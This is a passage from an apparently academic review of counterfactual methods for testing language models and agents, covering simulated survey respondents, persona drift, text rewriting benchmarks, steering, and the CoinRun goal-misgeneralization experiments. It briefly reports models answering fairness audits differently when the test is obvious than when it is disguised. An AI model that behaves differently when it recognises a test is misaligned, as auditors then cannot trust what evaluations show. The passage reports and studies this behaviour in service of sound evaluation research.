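Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguity. "The product is priced at $5" can introduce two questions: what the customer would do if someone set the price at $5, and what the customer does when the price happens to be $5. The answers differ, but the prompt is the same, so a model that gets one right must get the other wrong. The two-line proof applies to any model, however capable. A better model might guess correctly more often which question the tester means, but the tester needs a clearer prompt to be able to ask both.

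Their remedy is to tell the model the experimental design, which experimenters normally hide from human subjects. The new prompt stated that a survey had drawn the price at random from a given range, and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know it was randomised. The model was then asked to predict the customer's answer. This reduced the error for every GPT model they tried, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and over 60%. GPT-4o-mini's error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which left its predictions still far from the human answers.

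The two prompts differ in more than the information about randomisation. The old one told the model to be a customer, and the new one told it to be an expert in predicting customers. The new one also gave the lowest and highest prices, which were zero and twice the regular price, so their midpoint was the regular price. A model that knows a product's regular price can better judge whether $5 is cheap. The gain may therefore come partly from the new role or the price range.

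Kong and colleagues provide a cleaner test. They added a short description of the study before the original prompt. In it, they told the models that the price varied from 0% to 200% of the regular value, without giving that range in dollars. Without the description, none of the five models reported (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1) reproduced the human pattern of falling demand. With it, all five did. GPT-4o now treated a price of zero as free, and its purchase rate fell steadily from nearly 100% at the lowest prices to around 40% at the highest.

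Describing the experimental design doesn't help if the model also reasons badly about the task. The same researchers simulated a crowdfunding game in which inventors can promise investors a bonus if a project fails to get funded. In the human experiment, more good projects got funding when inventors chose whether to offer the bonus than when chance decided. GPT-4o produced the opposite result, even when the prompt described the design. It matched the human result only when the prompt also told it to work out probabilities and expected payoffs step by step. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the human result with the description alone.

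Gui and Toubia also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on their human survey data, with or without a description of the randomisation, and tested it on kinds of products absent from this training. In a second version, they added 10,000 Amazon purchases, which are misleading because they include no decisions not to buy. The table gives the average error.

| Description of the randomisation | Survey data only | Survey and Amazon data |
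|---|---|---|
| Neither in training nor in testing | 0.134 | 0.233 |
| In testing only | 0.128 | 0.126 |
| In training only | 0.130 | 0.145 |
| In both | 0.113 | 0.120 |

The description made little difference until the Amazon data was added, and then it prevented most of the harm. It may have worked only as a label that separated the survey questions from the Amazon ones, and another label might have done as well, so the model didn't necessarily understand randomisation.

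A statement about randomness can also fail. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed one attribute of a simulated user and looked for changes in unrelated choices. For instance, a user's attitude to risk could affect whether the model picked a vivid tangerine phone case or a muted pewter one. All thirteen models showed such shifts. For five open models, the researchers then added a sentence about the user's preference in the unrelated choice. When the sentence gave a definite preference, at most 3.6% of 477 test cases still shifted by more than 0.15 in probability, compared with 38% to 76% when it said the user had no preference.

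They then simulated a choice between a volatile fund and a stable one. The prompt said that the user had no colour preference and that the brochures' colours were random. When the volatile fund had a vivid brochure and the stable fund a muted one, switching the user from cautious to risk-loving raised the chance of choosing the volatile fund by 95 percentage points. With the colours swapped, the same switch raised it by only 69.5 points. Three of the five models had large gaps and two had almost none. Two of the models with large gaps correctly reported the user's indifference to colour at least 97% of the time, so asking a model whether it has registered an instruction is a poor check on whether the instruction works.

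Ren and colleagues traced much of the unwanted influence to the model's attention, the internal links through which it uses earlier words. Blocking the links from the options and the question back to the description of the target attribute reduced the unrelated shifts by 72% to 88%, but it also removed nearly all of the attribute's intended effect. The open models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, and much larger ones may follow such instructions better.

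### Detecting drift with negative control outcomes

Dafoe and colleagues used negative control outcomes to check what human readers inferred, and Lin and colleagues use them to detect drift. They start two copies of the same simulated person, give each a different treatment, and then ask about race, citizenship, political party or ideology. Each question goes into a separate branch of the conversation, so no answer can influence another. If the answers differ between treatments, the simulated population has shifted. The measure is the total variation distance:

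TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(z | A = 1, L) − P(z | A = 0, L)|

Here z runs over the possible answers. If 60% of the simulated people call themselves Republicans and 40% Democrats under one treatment, and the shares are reversed under the other, the distance is 0.2.

The first of the three experiments was a survey on immigration. Before the question, the model received a statement either that many people think border security should be a top concern, or that immigrants contribute to the economy and reform should come first. In the other two, a simulated reader or film-goer talked to a recommendation program that had instructions to be positive or negative about a particular title. The simulated people had only an age and a sex, taken from real respondents. Most models simulated 100 people, 30 times each per treatment, while Gemini 3 Flash simulated ten people five times each.

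The answers to the control questions differed substantially in all three experiments. The paper plots the distances and compares them only in words. In the survey, most of the six models drifted by similar amounts, but the smallest, Gemma-3-4B, drifted much more. In the conversations about books and films, drift varied widely, and Gemma-3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B hardly drifted at all on films. Lin and colleagues suggest that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring context. The film results fit this, but the survey result for Gemma-3-4B contradicts it.

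The researchers note that some of the measured distance is chance. If a yes-or-no question splits evenly and there is no drift, 30 answers per treatment will still give an average distance of about 0.10, and five will give about 0.25. A tester can find this chance level by comparing two batches of answers under the same treatment. The choice of questions also matters, because reading a statement can't change a person's race but might change how urgent that person thinks climate change is. The survey used both kinds of question. If a model often refuses to answer, as GPT-OSS-20B sometimes did, its drift can go undetected.

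To reduce the drift, Lin and colleagues asked the simulated people for more details about themselves, two at a time. For each person, they pooled the answers from both treatments, picked one set at random, and added it to the description. They then ran both treatments again with the same added details.

- In the survey, details such as region, income, education and marital status at first increased the distance for several models, including Gemma-3 and Qwen3.
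- Religion and religious attendance reduced it for many models in all three experiments.
- Questions close to the topic, such as whether the person works in an industry that employs many immigrants, reduced it further.
- In the conversations, added details clearly helped Gemma-4-31B with both books and films, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-3-4B with books, and both versions of Qwen3 with films. They did little for GPT-OSS-20B.

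The estimated treatment effects also changed when the first details were added, then stabilized, which suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates. The falling distances are a little harder to interpret, because a fuller description makes answers more uniform, and that alone lowers the part of the distance due to chance. If 95% of the answers are "yes" under both treatments, 30 answers per treatment give a chance distance of about 0.04 instead of 0.10.

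### Is it wrong to infer the context?

One defence of the models is that they are right to treat the changed wording as evidence. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user asking what colour a football is. A user who writes "color" probably means the brown American ball, while one who writes "colour" probably means the black and white one, so a model that ignored the spelling would be less helpful. On this view, a high price is evidence about the shop, and a tester who wants the model to disregard the price should say so.

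This is right about the ambiguous prompt, and Gui and Toubia agree that the correlations are realistic and sometimes useful. But this doesn't show that the model's answers were correct, even for the question about prices as they happen to occur. For that, simulated demand would have to vary with price as real purchases do with real prices, and the study compared the model only with a survey that randomised prices.

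The defence is weaker when the prompt has already removed the ambiguity. In the test with the two funds, the models were told that the brochure colours were random and that the user didn't care about them, but the colours still affected three models' choices.

It also helps to distinguish the inferences a person would make from the changes the model makes to that person. A shopper who sees a high price may conclude that the product is good. Raising the price in a real shop would have that effect too, so a simulation should include it. But what the shopper paid last month is in the past and should stay the same whatever today's price is. A prompt that mentions only the price leaves the model to infer whether to change her beliefs, her history, or both.

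Even a correct inference is not always a good basis for an answer. Jin, Heil and colleagues consider it harmful for a model to infer a student's social background from how a question is written and give poorer students worse help, even if the inference is accurate.

### Tests of the model's own decisions

So far the model has stood in for people. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) distinguishes this from studying the behaviour of AI for its own sake. A claim about people needs evidence that the model's answers match theirs, but when the model itself is the subject, a difference from people is a finding.

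Such evidence for claims about people is mixed. Hewitt and colleagues, whose work Gui and Toubia describe, had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American studies. The predicted effects correlated with the actual ones at 0.85 but were systematically too large. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews many such comparisons and notes that researchers differ in how far they claim their results will generalise. A good record on past experiments is some reason to trust a simulation, but it can't rule out drift in a new experiment.

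When a model itself makes the decision in shopping or résumé screening, there is no outside population that the edit should have left unchanged. The effect of the edit is still f(e(x)) − f(x), and whatever the model infers from the changed detail is part of how it decides. For example, a shopping agent that avoids cheap goods because they might be close to expiry will do the same in a real shop.

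A shopping test can remove some of an agent's guesswork about what competing products cost by putting their prices on the same page. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) shows agents several listings at once that are identical except for price. In one version a single listing is cheaper than the rest, and in another every price is random.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tests whether agents respond to price or to other features that accompany a low price. Agents responded strongly to price, and even more strongly when the two products had the same rating. When the researchers also made the prices equal, the effect largely disappeared. If the agents had been responding to something else about the cheaper products, the effect would have remained. This rules out other features on the page as the cause, but not conclusions that an agent draws from the price itself.

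Those conclusions matter once the tester tries to explain the effect. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a program that searches for input features that change a model's decisions but never appear in its written reasoning. The program found effects of gender, race, fluency and formal writing. The paper warns that confounders may explain some of these effects and treats them all as candidates for further testing. Formal writing, for example, may also suggest more education.

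Negative control questions are still useful here, but for a different purpose. Suppose an auditor changes the name on a résumé and asks the model what it can tell about the applicant's upbringing. A changed answer would mean that a simulation of that applicant had gone wrong, but in an audit of the model's own decisions it reveals a possible reason for the decision. To test whether it is the actual reason, the auditor can state the same upbringing in both résumés and see whether the gap between the decisions shrinks, though stating it may give it too much weight.

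Revealing the design is a bad idea when the question is about the model's own conduct, because the announcement changes the conditions under which the model decides. It helps in a simulation because the question there is about a customer who doesn't know that the price is random. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) shows how much the format can matter. When the comparison was obvious, models always rated candidates as equal if they differed only in demographic details, or only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When the comparison was disguised, the models never gave a tie. Asked to describe the obvious version in their own words, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The candidates in that version were also otherwise identical, so the experiment can't separate the effect of recognising the test from the effect of identical qualifications.

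## Rewriting a text so that one described fact differs

A fact in a story is harder to change than a name on a résumé, because other sentences may depend on it. Suppose a text says that Lee Harvey Oswald, probably acting alone, shot President Kennedy, and that Kennedy died. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues use this old example from philosophy to distinguish two ways of removing Oswald's shot. In the counterfactual rewrite, Kennedy lives, because nobody else was shooting. In the rewrite that comes from conditioning, we learn that Oswald did not fire but still accept that Kennedy died, so somebody else must have shot him.

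The factorisation theorem applies to texts in the same way as to pictures, as long as the text reveals the relevant facts. An editor should change the fact, keep whatever it doesn't cause, and update its consequences to match. Texts also contain words such as "because" and "despite", which express how facts are related. If a school closed "because of the storm", a rewrite in which it stays open needs "despite the storm", even though the storm hasn't changed.

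The changed fact may also be about the writer rather than the story. A reviewer's opinion of a film doesn't affect the plot, but it does affect which scenes the reviewer mentions. If an editor reverses the opinion by changing as few words as possible, the review will still describe the plot accurately, but it will also keep the scenes that suited the old opinion.

### What people change when they revise

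In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues gave each of about 2,500 film reviews to two editors, who had to reverse the opinion. The researchers found eight common kinds of edit, including these:

- **Different adjectives.** A "captivating" thriller became "mind numbing".
- **Facts turned into hopes.** A world that was fantastic became one that was "supposed to be fantastic".
- **Sarcasm.** One editor put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and asked who the film-makers were kidding.
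- **Weaker praise.** A film that had become more and more intriguing became only slightly more so.
- **New ratings.** Three stars out of ten became eight.

The instructions left the editors a lot of freedom. On average, the two editors of a review both changed only 25.5% of the positions that either one changed. This overlap was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest.

Editors also replaced words that carry no opinion. When they made a positive review negative, "movie" and "film" were among the words they most often removed and most often inserted, probably because they rewrote whole phrases. The language model BERT learned to distinguish revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. One likely clue is that revised reviews keep the topics of the originals. The sarcastic review still discusses the film's depth and realism, which a bored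 reviewer might not have mentioned.

In another test, the researchers deleted the edited words from the original reviews and trained classifiers on what was left. Three simple classifiers still predicted the opinion correctly in 58% to 60% of reviews, though BERT did no better than chance. These results don't show whether the remaining words predict opinion because they reveal the genre, which a correct edit should preserve, or because they include effects of the opinion that the editors should have changed but missed.

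The same study used pairs of sentences, labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Editors changed one sentence and kept the other. BERT could hardly distinguish these revisions from the originals, perhaps because less of the original text remains after an editor changes a short sentence. But a revision that is hard to detect can still describe an unlikely situation. For example, one editor made sure that a woman on a bicycle was tall by putting her in a competition for people above seven feet.

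The revisions were useful for training even if they didn't show what the reviewer would really have written with the opposite opinion. A simple word-based classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews got 80% of originals right but only 51% of revisions. Adding the revisions to its training data raised its accuracy to 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on revisions. Adding the same number of original reviews instead raised accuracy on revisions only to 54.3%. "Horror" had predicted a negative review and "romantic" a positive one, but editors left such words in both versions, so adding the revisions broke these correlations.

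### Human rewrites and matched reviews

CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews published in 2022, applies the method to narrower facts. Its makers took 2,299 reviews and asked people to change one judgement in each, for instance from bad food to good food (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022, *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*). With the edits, the collection has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text's opinion of the food, service, noise and ambiance as positive, negative or unknown, and gave the text an overall rating of one to five stars.

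Researchers can also use these labels to find a matching review, which takes less work than rewriting one. If a review praises the food and service but complains about noise, they can look for another that criticises the food but has the same labels for the other three concepts. However, someone else wrote that second review, perhaps about a different restaurant, so the two texts can also differ in length, style, the dishes they mention and anything else the labels don't cover.

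Wu and colleagues compared the two sources by using them to train causal proxy models. A proxy imitates the classifier being explained. It learns to predict the classifier's output for the original review, and also for the changed review when given only the original and a marker meaning, say, "food becomes negative". Another version replaces the marker with a change to the proxy's internal activity. The trained proxy can estimate the effect of a change without anyone writing the changed text.

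The researchers measured each proxy's error as the distance between the change it predicted in the classifier's output and the actual change on a human rewrite. For a BERT classifier, the best earlier method had an error of 0.74. The marker version had an error of 0.63 when trained on matched reviews and 0.45 when trained on human rewrites. Training on human rewrites also gave lower errors for the other three classifiers.

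This comparison favours human rewrites because they are used as the correct answers in the test. A proxy trained on them can learn the editors' habits as well as the effects of food and service. The editors also tried to change only the chosen fact, so the benchmark measures something close to a direct effect. If a bad meal would also have made a diner less patient with the waiter, the rewrite leaves that out.

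### Asking a language model for the rewrite

A researcher who has a causal diagram can use it to tell a language model what to preserve in a rewrite. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) instruct the model to change one concept and hold the confounding concepts fixed, while letting the effects of the changed concept vary. To measure a direct effect instead, they also hold fixed the concepts that lie between cause and outcome. On CEBaB, these rewrites explained classifiers better than the other methods tested, although finding a matching review was up to 1,000 times faster than generating a rewrite.

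They also prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals rank concepts in the true order of their effects. The proof shows that the classifier's expected output on the approximate texts equals its expected output under the intervention. The guarantee applies to a language model's rewrites only if they meet that condition, and instructing the model to hold something fixed doesn't ensure that it does so.

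*LIBERTy* (2026) avoids the problem by specifying the whole process that produces the text. A program passes the changed concept through the equations of a structural causal model, and a language model writes a text from the resulting values, with random sampling switched off. As with a rendered scene, this gives the exact counterfactual for a text produced by that process, but not for one written by a person.

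Raghavan and colleagues tested what happens when the user gives no causal instructions. In their 2026 benchmark, CoBe, a model has to rewrite each of 2,377 scenarios, averaging 38 words, to show what would have happened if one event had been different. The correct procedure is the three-step one for counterfactuals described at the start.

In one scenario, Professor Vance has noticed that whenever he plays classical music on the drive to his observatory, the night sky stays clear. Last night he drove in silence, and clouds hid a rare comet. If the story is rewritten so that he played classical music, the clouds should still arrive, because music doesn't affect the weather. In the professor's experience, the probability of a clear sky given music is 1, but the probability that music would have cleared last night's sky is 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rewrite followed the correlation, clearing the sky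 and giving him a brilliant view.

In another scenario, a surgeon sees a fractured thigh bone on a scan and schedules an operation. The staff find everything in order and prepare the operating room. The user asks what would have happened if the surgeon had recommended physiotherapy. The bone should still be broken, and in the benchmark's sample answer the baffled staff report the matter to the medical board. Claude Opus 4.7 instead described the bone as intact, with some inflammation that suited physiotherapy, and the staff processed the referral. Raghavan and colleagues present the scenario as a case study for teaching staff when to report a bad decision, but Claude's version contains no bad decision.

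The music and the weather are unrelated, but the fracture is a cause of the surgeon's decision. Claude backtracked by changing the fracture to explain the new decision.

### Error types and scores

The benchmark checks each rewrite for five kinds of error:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Changing something the event doesn't cause | High-carbon steel breaks in a forge. Asked for a version in which it doesn't break, Claude Opus 4.7 lowered the carbon content. |
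| Failing to change a consequence | Rain floods a field and stops football practice. The sport becomes badminton, but a wet court still stops practice. |
| Using the wrong connecting word | Qwen-7B wrote that a server room stayed cool "due to" a heatwave. |
| Getting a quantity wrong | A film now appears online on its release day, so cinema takings should fall. Mistral-7B gave impressive digital sales instead. |
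| Contradicting an unstated fact | A woman walks east over a bridge at 8 am, facing the sun. Llama3-8B moved the walk to 6 pm and kept the sun in front of her. |

A rewrite counts as valid only if it passes every check that applies. These are the average shares of valid rewrites over three ways of phrasing the request:

| Model | Valid rewrites |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.7% |
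| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.4% |
| Gemma-27B | 48.5% |
| Phi-4 | 43.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 36.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 33.6% |

The top three models average 53.94%, and the differences between them are small compared with the reported margins of about two points. They were their companies' leading models in April 2026, so newer ones may do better. Across all eight models, the most common failure was changing something the event doesn't cause. GPT-5.4-Pro did better than average on this but was the weakest of the top three at changing quantities. Claude Opus 4.7 was very good with quantities but had trouble keeping unstated facts fixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled connecting words well but changed earlier events slightly more often.

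The scores are probably too low, because the automatic judge was strict. Three human experts and the judge, Claude Opus 4.7, assessed the same 100 rewrites by one model. The published agreement rates imply that the human majority accepted 67 and the judge only 48. In 21 of their 23 disagreements, the judge rejected a rewrite that the humans accepted. If the same pattern holds for the top three models, people would have accepted about 70% of their rewrites, compared with the judge's 54%. Raghavan and colleagues defend the judge, citing its greater knowledge of subjects such as chemistry and its stricter standard for grammar. But all three experts agreed on only 65 of the rewrites.

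Some of the official answers are also debatable. In one scenario, a person going to a morning ceremony at a temple hears that parking fills up early and leaves home before sunrise. When asked to rewrite the story so that parking was plentiful, GPT-5.4-Pro had the person leave after sunrise. The benchmark marked this wrong because the ceremony was still in the morning, but many readers would say that the person left early because of the parking. As with the grocery bag in the garden, the right edit depends on a causal diagram that the text doesn't fully specify.

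It is also unclear whether the models can't make the right edit or interpret the request differently. Raghavan and colleagues think misreading is unlikely, because accuracy hardly changed between the three phrasings. But all three ask only for a rewrite in which the event is different, and none tells the model to leave earlier events unchanged. A model that interprets each one as a request for a plausible alternative story would do equally badly on all three. Adding "keep everything that happened before this the same" would help separate the two explanations. The benchmark omits such instructions by design, because it tests how models respond to ordinary users.

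### Steering a model to write paired texts

Researchers can also change the model that writes the text. Steering alters the model's internal activity while it writes, for example to make the text more polite. Knowledge editing changes the model's parameters so that it states a different fact. To see what else changes, researchers need to know what the altered model would have written in place of a particular sentence.

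Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, answer this by treating the language model as a structural causal model. At each step, the model gives every possible next word a score s. The procedure adds a random number u to each score and picks the word with the highest total:

next word = the w for which s(w) + u(w) is largest

A language model can choose each word by adding a random number to every candidate word's score and taking the word with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, this picks words with exactly the model's usual probabilities. The researchers infer random numbers that could have produced the original sentence, alter the model, and run it again with the same numbers.

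The same edit to a model can change one sentence and leave another unchanged, depending on the random numbers added to the model's scores. As an invented example, suppose the original model scores "Paris" at 3 and "Rome" at 1 as the location of the Louvre, and an edit changes the scores to 1.5 and 2. If the random numbers are 0.2 for Paris and 0.9 for Rome, the totals change from 3.2 and 1.9 to 1.7 and 2.9, so the model writes "Rome" instead of "Paris". If they are 1.4 and 0.3, the totals change from 4.4 and 1.3 to 2.9 and 2.3, and the model still writes "Paris".

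Researchers used a published editing method to change GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. They then generated counterfactual versions of 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the museum in Paris. Of these versions, 54.6% placed it in Rome and the rest still said Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the founder went from a Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to a Pope Hadrian in 1108. A papal founder might explain why a museum is in Rome, but he would be a cause of its location rather than an effect of it.

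They also tested several ways of altering a model on sentences that began with the opening words of random Wikipedia articles. These sentences had nothing to do with what the alterations targeted, so a precise alteration should have left them the same. Knowledge editing was the most precise method, but its sentences still differed from the originals by 10% to 15% on a standard measure of how many changes turn one text into another. Steering towards honesty or a different gender, and training to follow instructions, changed the sentences more. Once one word differs, the model has a different context for every later word, so small changes accumulate.

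Other procedures can sample words with the same probabilities as the Gumbel procedure but could give different counterfactual sentences. The researchers acknowledge this and justify their choice mainly by its simplicity and its long use in studies of decision-making. The models of grey hair had the same problem, since they fitted the same photographs but gave different results for one man.

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, use steering to prepare experiments on readers. In one example, a researcher might ask what makes a comment at a California council meeting seem civil. Feldman and colleagues start with a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. They use labelled texts to find features associated with civility,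 then turn up one feature by different amounts while the model writes a response to a given text.

Turning up a feature doesn't always put more of it in the text. Some features hardly responded, and others showed no change at first and then jumped. The researchers therefore measured how strongly the feature was present in each finished text, and preferred features whose presence rose steadily without making the writing incoherent. Features from the middle layers of the three models they tested usually scored best. But they warn that steering is rarely "surgical" and, as with user drift in simulated people, can change other things too. For example, a model steered towards politeness might also write longer comments.

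### When the text reveals the treatment

To study the effect of a text, a researcher must first decide which of its properties is the treatment. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, call the rule for this a codebook function. It might label a candidate's biography "lawyer" or "not a lawyer". The researcher then wants to adjust for everything else in the text, but the treatment is part of the text too.

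In an invented example, polite wording raises readers' support for a comment by 10 points, and every 10 extra words raise it by another 2. Steering towards politeness also makes comments longer, so the polite ones average 80 words and the rude ones 50. The polite comments therefore get 10 + 6 = 16 points more support on average. A researcher who compares only polite and rude comments of the same length gets the correct effect of 10 points.

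Length is easy to measure, but tone, topic and many other features might have changed as well. Adjusting for the whole text would account for all of them, but it would leave no polite and impolite comments to compare, because comments with the same text are equally polite. In symbols, P(T = 1 | X) is always 0 or 1, where T is the treatment and X the full text. This violates positivity, the requirement that both versions of the treatment be possible for every value of the variables held fixed. The adjustment is usually made through an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's content. An embedding that keeps less information makes some comparisons possible but may miss features that matter.

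Feldman and colleagues propose removing the treatment from the embedding and adjusting for what remains. In their main method, they predict each number in the embedding from the treatment and subtract the prediction. In a simpler version, they drop the direction in which the embeddings vary most, because it often carries most of the information about the treatment.

They prove a limit on the resulting error, provided that each value of the stripped embedding still occurs with both polite and rude texts. The estimated effect is wrong by at most 2Lδ, where δ is the largest remaining difference in other features between polite and rude texts with the same stripped embedding, and L is the most that the expected response can change per unit of difference in those features. If steering changed nothing but the target, δ would be 0 and no adjustment would be needed.

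The limit is useful only if δ is small, and the subtraction does not ensure that. Suppose one number in the embedding is the comment's length. Subtracting each group's average gives an 80-word polite comment and a 50-word rude one the same value, 0, so the method treats them as alike and the estimate goes back to 16 points. Here δ is 30 words and L is 0.2 points per word, so the theorem allows an error of up to 12 points, and the actual error is 6. The procedure cannot distinguish the treatment itself from a side effect of steering that accompanies it, so it removes both.

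The simulations by Feldman and colleagues don't test this weakness well. The researchers generated 607,500 texts with three language models and simulated readers' responses with a true average effect of 5. Adjusting for stripped embeddings gave much smaller errors than adjusting for full ones. But the researchers had built the responses from the stripped embeddings, which therefore contained everything relevant besides the treatment. Real readers may respond to the differences that the subtraction removes. The researchers did guard against another source of bias by using only starting texts that had produced both strong and weak versions of the feature.

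Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, consider an instructor who wants a course description that attracts more students. Almost no description occurs twice, so comparing two exact descriptions won't work. Instead, they score each description for a feature such as formality, keeping the scores away from 0 and 1 so that both values of the feature stay possible. Then they compare average enrolment when formal descriptions become more common with average enrolment when informal ones do. Their program searches for the feature with the largest effect.

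This ensures overlap, but the formal descriptions may still differ from the informal ones in other ways. The comparison therefore measures the effect of shifting towards the kind of description that tends to be formal, not the effect of formality alone. It also assumes that the recorded facts about each course, such as subject and meeting time, account for whatever influences both the description and enrolment. To keep the advice practical, Wibisono and Wang limit the search to changes in style that preserve the content, since an instructor can't change a statistics course into an organic chemistry course.

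Egami and colleagues describe another risk in searching for an influential feature. If researchers choose a feature because it seems to affect responses, and then measure its effect on the same responses, they may mistake noise for an effect. They should therefore find the feature in one part of the data and estimate its effect in the rest.

A tester can run a language model on as many versions of a text as she likes, which she can't do with a human reader. If the polite comment came out at 80 words and the rude one at 50, she can also ask for a rude comment of 80 words and a polite one of 50, then compare all four combinations of tone and length. She still has to check what else the extra rewrites changed, since padding a rude comment to 80 words may also add arguments.

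## Changing what an agent observes versus changing its environment

Unlike a classifier, which is finished once it has labelled a picture, an agent keeps acting, and each action affects what it observes next. Changing the picture an agent receives can therefore produce different results from changing the world behind it, even when the edited picture looks exactly as it would if the world had changed.

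### An object painted out or removed

At each step t, a video game has a state sₜ, which records where everything is and how it is moving. The game renders the state as a picture, oₜ = g(sₜ). The agent chooses an action based on the picture, aₜ = f(oₜ), and the rules of the game produce the next state, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ).

Erasing an object from one picture changes the observation oₜ but not the state sₜ. The edit can affect the rest of the game only through the agent's action aₜ, and the next picture comes from sₜ₊₁, which still contains the object. Removing the object from the state also changes the picture, but the transition function T takes the state as input, so the change persists and alters what the agent's actions do.

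Suppose an agent has to walk along a corridor from square 0 to square 5, with a rock on square 3. Each step takes one second. If the picture the agent sees shows a rock on the next square, the agent jumps over it, which takes three seconds. If the agent walks into the rock, it loses a second and stays where it was.

| What the tester does | Time to reach square 5 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 seconds |
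| Paints out the rock in one frame, when the agent is next to it | 7 seconds |
| Paints out the rock in every frame | Never arrives |
| Removes the rock from the game | 5 seconds |
| Removes the rock but paints it into every frame | 6 seconds |

When the agent is next to the rock, the frame with the rock painted out is identical to the frame from a game without a rock, and the agent takes a step in both cases. For a classifier, identical pictures would mean that the edit and the factor have the same effect. But the agent's step succeeds only in the game without the rock. Painting the rock out for one frame delays the agent by a second, while removing the rock saves it a second.

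The single-frame edit shows whether the agent's choice at that moment depends on seeing the rock. Painting the rock out of every frame shows what the agent would do if its camera couldn't detect rocks. Removing the rock itself from the corridor shows how the agent would do in an empty corridor. If the rock is removed but its image stays in the camera frames, the agent still takes the usual six seconds, so removing the rock saves time only if the agent can see that it is gone.

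Many game-playing agents receive the last four frames together, so an edited frame stays in their input for four steps. An agent with a longer memory might also react to the rock suddenly disappearing and returning.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The agent learned to finish these levels reliably, but a goal of getting the coin and a goal of reaching the end of the level would explain its success equally well.

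To separate these, the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable place in the level itself. The agent generally ignored it and continued to the end. Painting a coin into the picture could also have shown whether the agent turned towards it. But reaching a painted coin would have brought no reward, so the score wouldn't have distinguished an agent that reached the coin from one that ran past it.

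An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would collect the coin if the coin were invisible, meaning present in the game but missing from the picture. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar test, in which the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's rate is therefore little evidence that it prefers coins, and the paper suggests that even the remaining difference may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

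Moving the coin can't show whether the agent learned to go right or to go to the wall, because every training level ended in a wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. Removing the wall only from the image couldn't have tested this, because the wall would still have stopped the agent.

The researchers also examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses actions. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference. When the agent could pass through the wall, the estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent didn't stop there. A tester who relied on the critic alone would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

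Other changes can test other pairs of hypotheses. The researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. The coin experiment does not show whether the agent failed to recognise a coin away from the wall or recognised it and ignored it.

Randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels largely fixed the problem, and the agent missed far fewer coins in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere. These were small networks trained from scratch on a single game, so we can infer little about current agents from their failure rates.

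### Testing saliency maps by changing the game

A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. Many methods produce one by blurring or covering small patches and measuring how the output changes, so they edit what the network observes. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers used these maps to explain game-playing agents, and found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

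Atrey and colleagues tested three hypotheses of this kind with Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that let an experimenter set the state directly. The game then draws the changed state as usual, so the image has none of the grey patches and blurs that the game could never show.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the wall of bricks, and a saliency map may highlight the area around the tunnel, suggesting the hypothesis that the agent is aiming at it. When the researchers shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient if it moved left and more salient if it moved right. This contradicts the claim that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels in general, though it might still aim at tunnels in some places.

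The second hypothesis concerned Amidar, a game like Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, so the agent might have been using the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues tried resetting the score every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, holding it constant, and making it count down from 3,000. They ran 50 samples of each for 1,000 steps. The changes reduced the agent's rewards to differing degrees, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the changes in reward and saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, so the saliency maps gave little indication of how much a change to the score would harm the agent's play.

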